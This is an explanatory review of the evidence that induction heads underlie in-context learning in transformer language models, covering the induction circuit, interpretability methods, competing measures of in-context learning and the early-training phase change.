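# Indirect Empirical Evidence About In-Context Learning in Large Language Models

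## What in-context learning is and why the evidence about large models is indirect

In-context learning is improvement at a task, or at predicting a text, that a language model gains from the text in its prompt while its weights stay unchanged. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and in most machine learning a system gets better at something only when they change. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3 some solved examples of a task, then an unsolved one, and left the weights alone. On most tasks its answers improved as the number of examples grew. A prompt of this kind can be very short:

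> cheese: fromage, bread: pain, water:

A capable model continues with "eau". Nothing in the line mentions French or translation, and without the two solved pairs, "water:" could have many plausible continuations. The model may learn something from the pairs, or it may only recognise a task that appeared many times in training. Brown and colleagues chose their terms to leave this open, so "in-context learning" covers both possibilities.

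How models learn in context has some bearing on safety. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out that in-context learning makes it harder to anticipate how a model will behave after a long prompt. In very small models, researchers traced the ability to one kind of component, the induction head. For large models, they had to argue from training curves, altered training runs and experiments on smaller models. Such evidence is indirect because nobody has identified the mechanism directly from the large model's weights or activations.

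### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) notes that the same word can be divided differently in different places, so "Ralph" may be one token after a space but two, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. At every position, the model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss there is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. If the loss falls by 0.4 nats, the probability of the right token has risen by a factor of about 1.5.

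Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). At every position, each layer adds its results to a running sum called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. A standard layer has an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block has several attention heads that work in parallel to move information from earlier positions to later ones. The MLP block applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

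An attention head does two things, with separate sets of weights. It computes a query from the current position and a key from each position it can see, and the match between query and key decides how much attention each position gets. Then it copies some information from the attended positions into the current one. If $x_i$ is the vector at the current position and $x_j$ the vector at an earlier one, the attention score is

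$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of learned weights. A second matrix, $W_{OV}$, governs what the head copies.

### The induction circuit

An induction head continues a pattern that has occurred earlier in the same text. Given the sequence [A][B] ... [A], it raises the probability of [B]. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that has already mentioned Michael Jordan. When "Michael" comes up again, "Jordan" is a better guess than "Jackson" or "Faraday".

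Suppose "Michael" is at position 10, "Jordan" at position 11, and "Michael" again at position 40. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that earlier token into the current position. Position 11 then encodes both its own token, "Jordan", and the fact that "Michael" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head computes its query at position 40 from the current token, "Michael", and its keys from the information the earlier head copied. The query matches the key at position 11, so the head attends there and copies the identity of "Jordan" into position 40, which raises the logit of "Jordan". Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the output of one head is used to compute the keys of another.

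The procedure works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where a head cannot succeed by knowing which words usually go together. To count as an induction head, a head must attend to the token that would come next if the pattern repeated (prefix matching) and increase that token's logit (copying).

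Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour because analysing the weights of large models was too hard. A head in a large model therefore counts as an induction head if it passes this test, even if its circuit is different. They report signs of a second circuit in GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. There, the early head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one. The behaviour is the same, but the information goes into the query instead of the key.

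Either way, the circuit needs two layers. In the first layer, $x_i$ and $x_j$ contain only their own tokens and positions, so the score $s_{ij}$ cannot depend on the token at $j-1$. For example, the head at position 40 would have to attend to position 11 because of the token at position 10, but the vector at position 11 does not yet contain information about that token. Once a previous-token head has added this information, a head in the next layer can compute a score close to $x_i^\top W x_{j-1}$, which is large when the two tokens match.

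Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a formal version of this argument. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, vectors of dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision solves the task on every sequence of length $n$, the product $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$. A two-layer transformer can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

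The proof uses a communication problem in which Alice holds a string of $k$ bits and Bob holds a position in it. To always name the bit at his position, Bob needs at least $k$ bits from Alice. Sanford and colleagues combine the two inputs into one sequence that alternates Bob's markers with Alice's bits. One question mark comes just before the bit Bob needs and another ends the sequence, so the correct induction output is that bit. A single attention layer computes ratios of sums over earlier positions, so Alice can compute her part of those sums and send it in a message of length proportional to $hmp$. If $hmp$ were much smaller than $k$, Bob could always name his bit from a message shorter than $k$ bits, which is impossible.

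The theorem covers only exact, general solutions to the task, so one-layer models can still imitate induction in special cases. For example, Elhage and colleagues found heads that, given the token "R", attend to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". Two-layer models don't have this restriction, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers also suffice for induction heads that match on any fixed number of preceding tokens.

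### Reading the algorithm from the weights

Direct mechanistic evidence comes from working out from a model's weights what algorithm it runs, much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. Elhage and colleagues did this in 2021 for transformers with one and two layers and no MLP blocks. Without MLPs, and with the attention patterns held fixed, the output is a linear function of the input tokens, so they could expand the model into a sum of separate paths from input to output. Multiplying out the matrices along each path gives a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, such a table has about 2.5 billion entries, but each entry has a simple meaning.

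In the one-layer models, the tables showed which token tends to follow which, along with many patterns in which an earlier token and the current one together make some next token more likely, as "keep" and "in" do for "mind". Most of the heads did a crude form of copying, repeating an earlier token wherever it seemed plausible. The tables also explained some of the models' mistakes, which is a good reason to trust the analysis. For example, a head that raises the probability of both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" must also raise that of "keep ... in bay", because separate matrices determine where it attends and what it predicts.

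In the two-layer model they examined, a single first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token and fed the keys of several second-layer heads, which were the induction heads. If the proposed circuit was right, the matrix that compares tokens and the matrix that copies them should both favour identical tokens, and so have mostly positive eigenvalues. Both matrices did in the induction heads. The heads also behaved as predicted on random sequences repeated three times.

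Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later tested the description in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. He replaced the attention patterns of the heads in a similar two-layer model with idealised ones and measured how much of each head's contribution to the loss this recovered. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99 percent. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, or to the first token when there were none, recovered about 65 percent. Adding matches on two tokens raised this to about 75 percent. Even in a two-layer model, then, the textbook algorithm leaves out about a quarter of what the induction head contributes.

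MLP blocks limited this method. They hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and because they are nonlinear, a model that includes them no longer splits into a sum of simple paths. Elhage and colleagues thought they could analyse even less than the remaining third, since many attention heads interact with the MLPs. To make progress, they would have needed individual neurons with a recognisable meaning, and they had found few.

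Depth is a separate problem because the number of paths through a model grows exponentially with the number of layers. At each layer of an attention-only model, a path can pass through one head or skip the layer. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 169 such paths. An attention-only model with GPT-3's 96 layers of 96 heads would have around $10^{190}$, and adding the MLPs would create more.

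Later work has partly overcome these obstacles. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) replaces the MLPs with a more interpretable component trained to approximate them. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) builds on that work to trace induction inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The prompt mentioned "Aunt Sally" and ended on a second "Aunt". The researchers found heads that marked "Sally" as a name following "Aunt", and later heads that used such information to attend to "Sally". When they removed the signal for "name of an aunt or uncle" from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped answering "Sally" and offered generic aunts' names. This is direct evidence about a large model, and the two-step circuit is recognisable in it. However, it covers only a few prompts and gives little indication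 of how much of the model's in-context learning works this way.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, looked at heads in the same model over a wider range of text and found induction heads throughout the model. They also note that researchers can break MLP blocks into interpretable units, though imperfectly, but do not yet know how to do the same for attention layers.

Work on reading raw weights has also advanced, but on much smaller models. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the middle blocks of three small transformers, including the MLPs, at about 7.1 million weights each. In all 15 runs, Claude's answer included the head that Kundu had identified as a copying head through measurements. When asked what language the networks were trained on, it answered English all 15 times, although only one of the three was trained on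 English. It seems that the attention circuit could be read from the weights but that much else, including the training language, could not.

### The hypothesis and its two forms

In 2022, before these newer tools existed, Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. Literal copying could hardly explain that much, so they proposed a looser version of the circuit. It completes [A\*][B\*] ... [A] with [B], where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B in the model's internal representation. For example, if A\* and B\* are English words and A and B are their French counterparts, the same operation that repeats a sentence could help translate it.

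The hypothesis has a weak form and a strong form, which need different evidence. The weak form is that induction heads contribute some in-context learning. A few clear cases are enough to establish this, and it would be surprising if it were false, since a head that copies earlier patterns will help wherever text repeats. The strong form is that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of any size. Establishing this requires a measure of total in-context learning and a way to rule out other contributors.

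Later evidence has been less favorable to the strong form. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) cites a comparison across twelve models by Yin and Steinhardt, who found that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for learning from solved examples, especially at larger scales. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task that the prompt demonstrates. Which type of head matters more may depend on what one counts as in-context learning. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models with two unusual architectures, removing induction heads did more damage to the prediction of tokens late in a text, while removing function-vector heads did more damage to learning from examples.

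### What Olsson and colleagues studied

The 2022 study covers 34 transformers. Some are small, with one to six layers, and were trained both with and without MLP blocks. Others have a modified attention mechanism that makes induction easier to form. The six "full-scale" models range from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The largest has less than a tenth as many parameters as GPT-3, which was released two years earlier.

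The researchers could study the small models much more closely. They saved 200 checkpoints, or copies of the model during training, for each small model but only 14 or 15 for each full-scale one. They also ran more than 50,000 ablations, in each of which they removed a single attention head and measured which predictions got worse. They ran these only on small models because larger models have more heads to remove and each test takes longer. The researchers estimate that the compute needed grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model a thousand times larger would need about ten thousand times as much.

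From this material they built six arguments, which draw on the timing of changes in training, altered architectures, ablations, examples of heads that do more than copy, the known circuit in small models, and the similarity of small models to large ones. They graded the result themselves, giving the strongest evidence they had for each claim:

| Induction heads contribute | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
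|---|---|---|---|
| some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| the majority of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The second word in each cell is more informative than the first. The evidence for the majority claim is rated "medium" both in small models with MLPs and in large models, but in the small models, removing induction heads reduced in-context learning. In the large models, induction heads and in-context learning appeared at about the same time, which would also happen if some third development caused both. The paper is slightly inconsistent about the weak form of the claim, since its text describes a strong case for all models while the table gives large models a "medium". The table seems more reliable, and the abstract is equally cautious, calling the evidence for larger models with MLPs correlational.

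Olsson and colleagues compare their approach to that of a neuroscientist studying part of a brain, who might watch it develop, examine patients with injuries to it, disturb it in animals, or look at a small number of neurons. Training checkpoints correspond to stages of development, ablations to injuries, changes in architecture to disturbances, and individual attention heads to neurons.

A neuroscientist cannot record every connection in a human brain or raise the same brain twice with one thing changed. A researcher with access to a transformer and enough computing power can read every weight and retrain the model with one thing changed, but lacks a way to explain what those billions of numbers compute. Olsson and colleagues used these options only in part, since they trained each model once and showed all the models that shared a dataset the same examples in the same order.

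## Choosing a measure of in-context learning

To test whether induction heads account for most in-context learning, researchers need to measure how much of it a model does. They can't do this directly, so they use a proxy, a behaviour that should go along with in-context learning. Three are common: how much lower a model's loss is on later tokens in a text than on earlier ones, its accuracy on a task after a few solved examples, and its ability to continue a repeated string of random tokens. These proxies sometimes give different results, and part of the dispute about induction heads comes from the choice between them.

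### Falling loss at later positions

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers on web text with a context of 1,024 tokens and recorded the loss at each position. For a model of a given size, the loss fell roughly as a power law in the position, so each doubling of the text read cut the loss by about the same proportion. They suggested that this pattern might come from correlations between distant words in language, or from the way transformers are built and trained. The pattern clearly depends on the data, since in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) language and video show a similar curve, but in images the loss is highest at the first pixels and near the centre of the picture.

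Olsson and colleagues reduced this curve to two points. If $L_t$ is the average loss at the $t$-th token over many texts, their measure is

$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

They called this measure the "in-context learning score". Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, renamed it token-loss difference, because most researchers use "in-context learning" for learning from examples. The sign is inconsistent in the 2022 paper. Its formal definition subtracts the loss at token 50 from the loss at token 500, which makes an improvement negative, but the paper's first argument uses the opposite order. Yin and Steinhardt use the order in the formula above, so a higher score means a larger improvement.

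Olsson and colleagues describe the two positions, tokens 50 and 500, as somewhat arbitrary. By token 50 a model has usually seen enough to identify the language and the kind of document, and token 500 is near the end of a 512-token context. But their models could read 8,192 tokens, so the measure covers only about the first sixteenth of their context.

To compute token-loss difference, a researcher needs the probability the model assigned to each token of an existing text. Anyone with the weights can get these probabilities, but a user who sees only a commercial model's answers cannot. Comparisons between models are cleanest when the models share a tokenizer. Otherwise, token 500 comes at different points in the same text, and the losses are in different units.

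The measure records a change in loss and ignores the level. Here are two invented models with the same score (perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between):

| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Perplexity at token 50 | Perplexity at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 3.2 | 2.8 | 24.5 | 16.4 | 0.4 |
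| Stronger model | 2.4 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 7.4 | 0.4 |

Both models' perplexity falls by about a third, since $e^{-0.4}$ is about 0.67. But the stronger model predicts better throughout, and is better at the 50th token than the weaker one is at the 500th.

The score can also rise when a model gets worse. When Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads other than induction heads from small attention-only models, most removals increased the score. They attribute this to models having two ways to predict some tokens, from general knowledge of language or from earlier text. Damage to the first way does more harm early in a text, when the model has little earlier text to use instead. If such damage raised the weaker model's losses to 3.6 at token 50 and 3.0 at token 500, the score would rise from 0.4 to 0.6.

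Some of the fall in loss belongs to the text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) starts from the fact that, if a text's statistics are the same throughout, the uncertainty about the next token cannot increase as a reader sees more of what came before. Call this remaining uncertainty, or entropy, $H_t$. A model's loss is then $H_t$ plus a shortfall $D_t$, the extra loss it suffers because its predictions are imperfect, and

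$$\Delta = (H_{50} - H_{500}) + (D_{50} - D_{500})$$

The first bracket is the same for every model. A model that ignored its context would score about zero, because its shortfall would grow by as much as the entropy fell. A perfect predictor has no shortfall, so its score would equal the first bracket. An imperfect model can score higher than that by being especially bad at token 50, so the best model need not have the highest score.

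Token-loss difference also compares different tokens, and the 50th token of a document may be harder or easier to predict than the 500th for reasons unrelated to context. The 2026 paper avoids this problem with the differential loss, which is the change in loss on one token when the model sees $n$ preceding tokens instead of $n-1$. A researcher could apply the same idea over a longer stretch by having the model predict the 500th token twice, first from all 499 preceding tokens and then from only the last 49.

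### Accuracy after a few examples

Brown and colleagues measured few-shot accuracy with prompts that typically held 10 to 100 solved examples, as many as would fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token context. They compared these with one-shot prompts, with a single example, and zero-shot prompts, with only an instruction.

This measure needs only the model's answers, so it works on closed models. Its main weakness is that it covers only the tasks somebody chose to test. It also counts each answer as either right or wrong, so it can miss partial improvement. A model that raises the probability of the right answer from 1 percent to 40 percent may still answer incorrectly, in which case its accuracy does not change.

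A high few-shot accuracy can mostly reflect what the model already knew. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3 percent correctly with no examples (zero-shot), 68.0 percent with one, and 71.2 percent with more, so the examples added about 7 points. The gain over zero-shot accuracy is a better measure of in-context learning than raw few-shot accuracy, but it can also mislead. Brown and colleagues point out that an instruction alone may leave the format of the answer unclear, even to a human. In such cases, an example may help only by showing what an answer should look like.

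Brown and colleagues tested eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot accuracy rose faster with size than zero-shot accuracy. On a task that required removing random symbols from a word, the larger models also gained more from each added example. They took this as a sign that larger models are better at learning in context, but warned against treating the 42-benchmark average as a rigorous measure. GPT-3 did poorly on some tasks even with examples, including ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another.

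### Repeated random tokens

The third proxy is the narrowest. A researcher draws a string of random tokens, repeats it, and checks whether the model predicts the second copy. With a vocabulary of 50,000 equally likely tokens, no model can get its average loss on the first copy below 10.8 nats, the natural logarithm of 50,000. The loss on the second copy can fall almost to zero, but only if the model uses the first.

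Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, used 1,000 strings of 25 tokens and stopped each second copy one token short, leaving the model to supply the last. This version of the test needs only the model's output. With access to the attention weights, researchers can also score each head. If the string has $s$ tokens and $A_{j,k}$ is the attention a head pays from position $j$ to position $k$, its prefix-matching score is

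$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

If a sequence of 25 tokens is repeated, position 30 holds the same token as position 5, so an ideal induction head at position 30 would put all its attention on position 6. A head that did this at every position in the repeat would score 1.

This score measures prefix matching but not copying, which the definition of an induction head also requires. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attended to the right place but made the token there less likely. A researcher who relied only on prefix matching would mistake these for induction heads.

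Success at this test is weak evidence of how much a model gains from ordinary text, which contains no random strings, or of its ability to pick up a task. Şahin and colleagues trained a standard 1-billion-parameter model. A quarter of the way through training, it completed 93.7 percent of the random strings. At the end of training, with five examples per prompt, it averaged 20.6 percent on 34 tasks such as naming capitals and translating words.

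### Why small and large models score the same

Olsson and colleagues found that token-loss difference was about 0.4 nats in nearly all their models once an early stage of training was over. A two-layer model scored about as well as one with 13 billion parameters, and only the one-layer models scored much worse. This is odd, since larger models are better at almost everything else, and it would be odder if the two-layer model really learned as much from its context as the large one.

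They first checked whether the choice of positions was responsible. They kept the end point at token 8,192, the last in the context, and varied the starting point. The scores still differed only slightly between models, and for some starting points the smaller models did a little better.

They then compared losses position by position. Large models predicted better than small ones everywhere, but most of their advantage appeared within the first ten tokens. Let $g_t$ be the small model's loss at token $t$ minus the large model's. Then

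$$\Delta_{\text{large}} - \Delta_{\text{small}} = g_{500} - g_{50}$$

If the gap has nearly reached its full size by token 10, it is about the same at tokens 50 and 500, and the two scores are nearly equal. A score measured from the first token would instead grow with model size. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models had a lower loss at every position except the first, where there is no earlier text to predict from, so $g_1$ is close to zero. The constant score covers only the text after token 50 and leaves out the earlier tokens, where larger models gain most of their advantage.

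It is less clear whether that early advantage counts as in-context learning. A large model that reads "The capital of Mongolia is" predicts the next word well partly because of those words and partly because it already knows the answer. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models need less information from the text because they know more about the world. Training also affects how well a model predicts early tokens. Kaplan and colleagues trained some models on contexts of only eight tokens, and even modestly sized ones could beat their largest models trained on 1,024-token contexts on the very earliest tokens, presumably because early tokens were all they had to learn to predict.

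It is still unclear why the later gain should be the same for models of all sizes. A reduction of 0.4 nats may be harder for a large model to achieve, because it already predicts the easy tokens well and must get the same reduction from harder ones. But as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, the large model's extra ability would then have to cancel the extra difficulty almost exactly. They also raise a simpler possibility, that the information a model gets from context overlaps little with what it gets by other means, so it does not become harder to extract as the model improves. For example, no model, however large, can know an invented surname in advance, but any model with working induction heads can repeat it once it has appeared.

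In GPT-3, by contrast, few-shot gains grew with model size, including over much of the range where token-loss difference stayed flat. The two groups of models differed in their data and training, so the comparison is not exact, but there are good reasons to expect the proxies to diverge. Ordinary text seldom contains lists of solved exercises. If one token in a hundred benefited from that kind of learning, a gain of one nat on those tokens would change the average loss by only 0.01 nats. Short tasks may also be too short to register. Five pairs of English and French words can take up fewer than 50 tokens, so all the learning from them would happen before the interval that token-loss difference covers.

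Olsson and colleagues expected the two kinds of measure to correlate on average, but Yin and Steinhardt found that they can depend on different heads even within one model. An explanation of token-loss difference therefore doesn't by itself explain few-shot learning. The flat score is no reason to think that small and large models learn tasks equally well, and GPT-3's results don't show that large models gain more from the later parts of an ordinary text.

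### How an average hides its source

Token-loss difference averages over every kind of token, and very different models can produce the same average. Suppose a share $c$ of positions are copyable, meaning that the right token can be found by looking up what followed the same token earlier. If the gain from context is $G_c$ at those positions and $G_r$ at the rest, the total is

$$\Delta = c\,G_c + (1-c)\,G_r$$

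Şahin and colleagues counted 31.7 percent of the tokens in their training data as copyable, meaning that the token and the one before it had already occurred as a pair in the same context. With that share, a score of 0.4 nats could come from a gain of 0.4 nats on every token, or from a gain of 1.26 nats on copyable tokens and none on the others. It could also come from gains of 1.0 nats on copyable tokens and 0.12 on the others, in which case copyable tokens would account for about four fifths of the score. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, which suggest very different things about what the model is doing.

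The formula is a simplification because the copyable share varies with position. A token at position 500 has ten times as much earlier text to match as one at position 50. A model could have a loss of 1.0 on copyable tokens and 3.0 on the rest, wherever they occur. If the copyable share rises from 10 percent at token 50 to 30 percent at token 500, the average loss drops from 2.8 to 2.4. The model gets the familiar score of 0.4 without getting better at predicting either kind of token. It uses its context to copy, but it has learned nothing about the text that would help it predict a new word.

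Şahin and colleagues concluded that token-loss difference mostly reflects copying, partly because its sudden rise early in training disappeared when they left out the copyable tokens. Copying from the prompt is still in-context learning under the broad definition, and a researcher interested in all the benefits of context should count it. But induction heads are copying heads, so a measure dominated by copyable tokens will tend to favour them over any other mechanism.

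Averaging over tokens can also hide when learning happens. Wang (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens through more than a hundred training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The models typically learned a given token within a short stretch of training, but they learned different tokens at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the underlying changes were gradual.

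### When the answer is already in the prompt

Few-shot accuracy also has a copying problem, because the answers to some tasks appear in the prompt. Researchers call these tasks extractive, and call tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt abstractive. In one of Şahin and colleagues' extractive examples, the prompt is "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:" and the correct answer is "pen", the first word of the list. In an abstractive example, the prompt is "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" and the correct answer is "Cairo", so the model must work out that the task is to name capitals and then supply one that isn't in the prompt.

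It is easy to mistake an extractive task for an abstractive one. When a model classifies reviews as positive or negative, the right label is not in the review, but it is often elsewhere in the prompt, because the examples carry labels and there are only a few possible ones. A model that ignores the review and repeats a label from the prompt will therefore be right much of the time.

Şahin and colleagues tested for this by choosing examples that never had the same answer as the question. The average accuracy of their ordinary model on the 34 abstractive tasks dropped from 20.6 to 15.1 percent. Almost all of the loss was on tasks where answers recur:

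| Task | Examples chosen freely | Examples with the answer excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 64.6% | 2.7% |
| News topic | 32.7% | 0.3% |
| Musician's instrument | 23.9% | 0.0% |
| Country's capital | 29.6% | 30.7% |
| Singular to plural | 63.9% | 63.9% |

The 2.7 percent score is not a fair measure of the model's ability to judge sentiment. If a task has two labels and the right one is excluded, all five examples must carry the wrong one, which strongly steers the model toward the wrong answer. Random guessing would score far higher than 2.7 percent. Copying labels from the examples raises the score when examples are chosen freely and lowers it when the right label is excluded, so the model's real ability probably lies between the two scores. Tasks in which every question has its own answer, such as forming plurals, avoid this problem.

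### Loss and task performance in long prompts

Because models can now read far longer prompts than in 2020, researchers have had to ask again whether low loss goes with good task performance. It generally does on short texts. Findings on long texts conflict, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025). Several groups that compared different models found no correlation between perplexity and long-context ability. Later work found a significant correlation among versions of a single model, LLaMA2-7B, whose context researchers had extended by different methods.

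*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) describes a case in which perplexity was misleading. Llama-2-7B was built for 4,096 tokens. Position interpolation, which compresses the positions in a longer text into that range, lowered the model's perplexity at 16,384 tokens from over 100 to about 15, but the model still got few arithmetic questions right at that length. The improvement came from the text outside the answers. On the answer tokens alone, perplexity was about 16, which is worse than the 10 that guessing evenly among the ten digits would give.

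Extra context can even hurt performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five open and closed models with filler between the evidence for a question and the question. As the filler grew, the models did worse at mathematics, coding and question answering, even when they could reproduce the evidence word for word. In natural text, earlier passages usually bear on later ones, so average loss can keep falling as the context gets longer, even while a model becomes less able to use a particular fact from far back.

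In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) made the most controlled comparison so far. They trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same data in the same order, varied a few details of the architecture, and extended the models to long contexts in the same way. On HELMET, a set of long-context tasks that includes in-context learning, scores at 32,000 tokens ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. The loss at the end of ordinary training accounted for 29 percent of the variation in these scores. The loss at the end of long-context training accounted for 6 percent, although one would expect it to be more informative.

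These models were deliberately similar and differed little on standard tests before the extension, so a wider range of models might show a stronger relation. But a 26-point difference in task scores corresponded to almost no difference in average loss. Most tokens in a long document are predictable from the last few sentences, and in an ordinary average they outweigh the few that are not. LongPPL, which computes perplexity only on tokens that require distant context, followed the task scores closely.

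## Tracking the measure and the suspected mechanism during training

A finished model gives a researcher only one value of the token-loss difference and one set of induction heads, which is too little to show a connection between them. Checkpoints saved during training give many such pairs. If induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, the token-loss difference should grow when the heads form and not before. Olsson and colleagues checked this in 34 transformers, and the result is the first of their six arguments for the hypothesis.

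### Scoring a head by its behaviour

To measure prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeated the string four times and put a start-of-sequence token in front. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, used a simpler version with only two copies of the string. Their score is the average given in the previous section, except that it also includes the last position of the second copy.

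In a very short context, a head can get a high score by chance. A head that spreads its attention evenly over four tokens gives each one a quarter. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that a head needed a score of 0.72 to exceed chance at the 1 percent level in a context of four tokens, but only 0.16 in a context of 16 tokens.

The copying score asks for something different, namely whether the head makes the attended token more likely. Olsson and colleagues took the vector that a head adds to the residual stream and applied the matrix that normally converts the model's final vector into logits. This gives the head's direct contribution $\ell_v$ to the logit of each token $v$. They subtracted the mean contribution $\bar\ell$, set negative values to zero, and computed the share of the remaining increase that goes to the attended token $a$:

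$$\frac{\max(\ell_a-\bar\ell,\,0)}{\sum_v \max(\ell_v-\bar\ell,\,0)}$$

The sum runs over the tokens in the sample. The rescaled share runs from −1, for a head that raises only other tokens, to 1, for a head that raises only the attended token.

The copying score measures only a head's direct effect on the model's output, so a head can score low if later layers still have to process what it writes. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that helped with translation scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying.

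Random tokens prevent a head from scoring well by relying on which kinds of words usually go together in real text. For example, after "Mr", a head that looks for surnames would attend to an earlier "Dursley" even if "Mr Dursley" had never occurred. The start-of-sequence token also matters. Olsson and colleagues forgot to include it in their copying test, and they note that without it, some heads that matched prefixes in real text would score oddly low. This is probably because many heads put much of their attention on the first token.

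Neither score has a natural cut-off, because heads fall along a continuum, but a distinct group scores far above chance. That group stands out more clearly in small models than in large ones. In small attention-only models, both scores agreed well with measures that Olsson and colleagues computed from the weights. This agreement is the main reason to trust the scores in models whose weights nobody can interpret.

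### Comparing checkpoints by their predictions

Two checkpoints can have the same average loss but make quite different mistakes. To capture such differences, Olsson and colleagues took 10,000 passages of 512 tokens, picked one position at random in each, and recorded every checkpoint's loss on those tokens. The resulting 10,000 numbers form the checkpoint's per-token loss vector. The vector describes a model by its predictions, so it can be used to compare models with different numbers of weights.

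The twelve small models, with 200 checkpoints each, give 2,400 vectors, or 2,400 points in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Principal component analysis reduces this to a picture on a flat page. First, subtract the average vector $\bar L$ from every vector $L$. Next, find the direction $v_1$ along which the points are most spread out, and then the direction $v_2$, at right angles to $v_1$, that captures the most of the spread that is left. The checkpoint's place on the page is

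$$\big((L-\bar L)\cdot v_1,\;(L-\bar L)\cdot v_2\big)$$

Connecting one model's checkpoints in order traces its path through training. Where the path is straight, the model's losses are changing in the same proportions on the same tokens. A sharp turn means the model has started to improve on different tokens. The plot leaves out movement in the other 9,998 dimensions, so a straight stretch doesn't prove that nothing else is changing.

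### The phase change

In models with at least two layers, the token-loss difference stayed below 0.15 nats at the start of training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there until the end. In the same window, some heads' prefix-matching scores jumped, and the path of per-token losses turned sharply. The ordinary loss curve also shows a bump, where the loss falls faster than just before or just after. For the large models, all this happened in about the first 1 or 2 percent of training. One-layer models showed none of these changes. Olsson and colleagues call the transition the phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

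The bump in the loss curve matters more than its size suggests, because the curve averages over so many tokens that a new ability such as arithmetic does not visibly change it. Any visible change must therefore affect a large share of the model's predictions. The rise in token-loss difference also does not depend on the two positions chosen. Before the phase change, the loss mostly stopped improving at around the 50th token of a text, but afterwards it kept falling at later tokens.

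Sources differ on when the phase change occurs. Olsson and colleagues put it at about 1 to 3 billion tokens when describing their small models, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives 2.5 to 5 billion for the models in their study. The two ranges barely overlap. Anyone using them to schedule checkpoints should start saving well before 1 billion tokens.

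Olsson and colleagues also considered whether a scheduled change in the training caused the transition. They reduced weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, at about 5 billion tokens, too late to explain the transition in the small models. But the learning rate rose for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the transition. The rising learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the one-layer models had the same schedule and no transition. Small models trained only on books went through the same transition.

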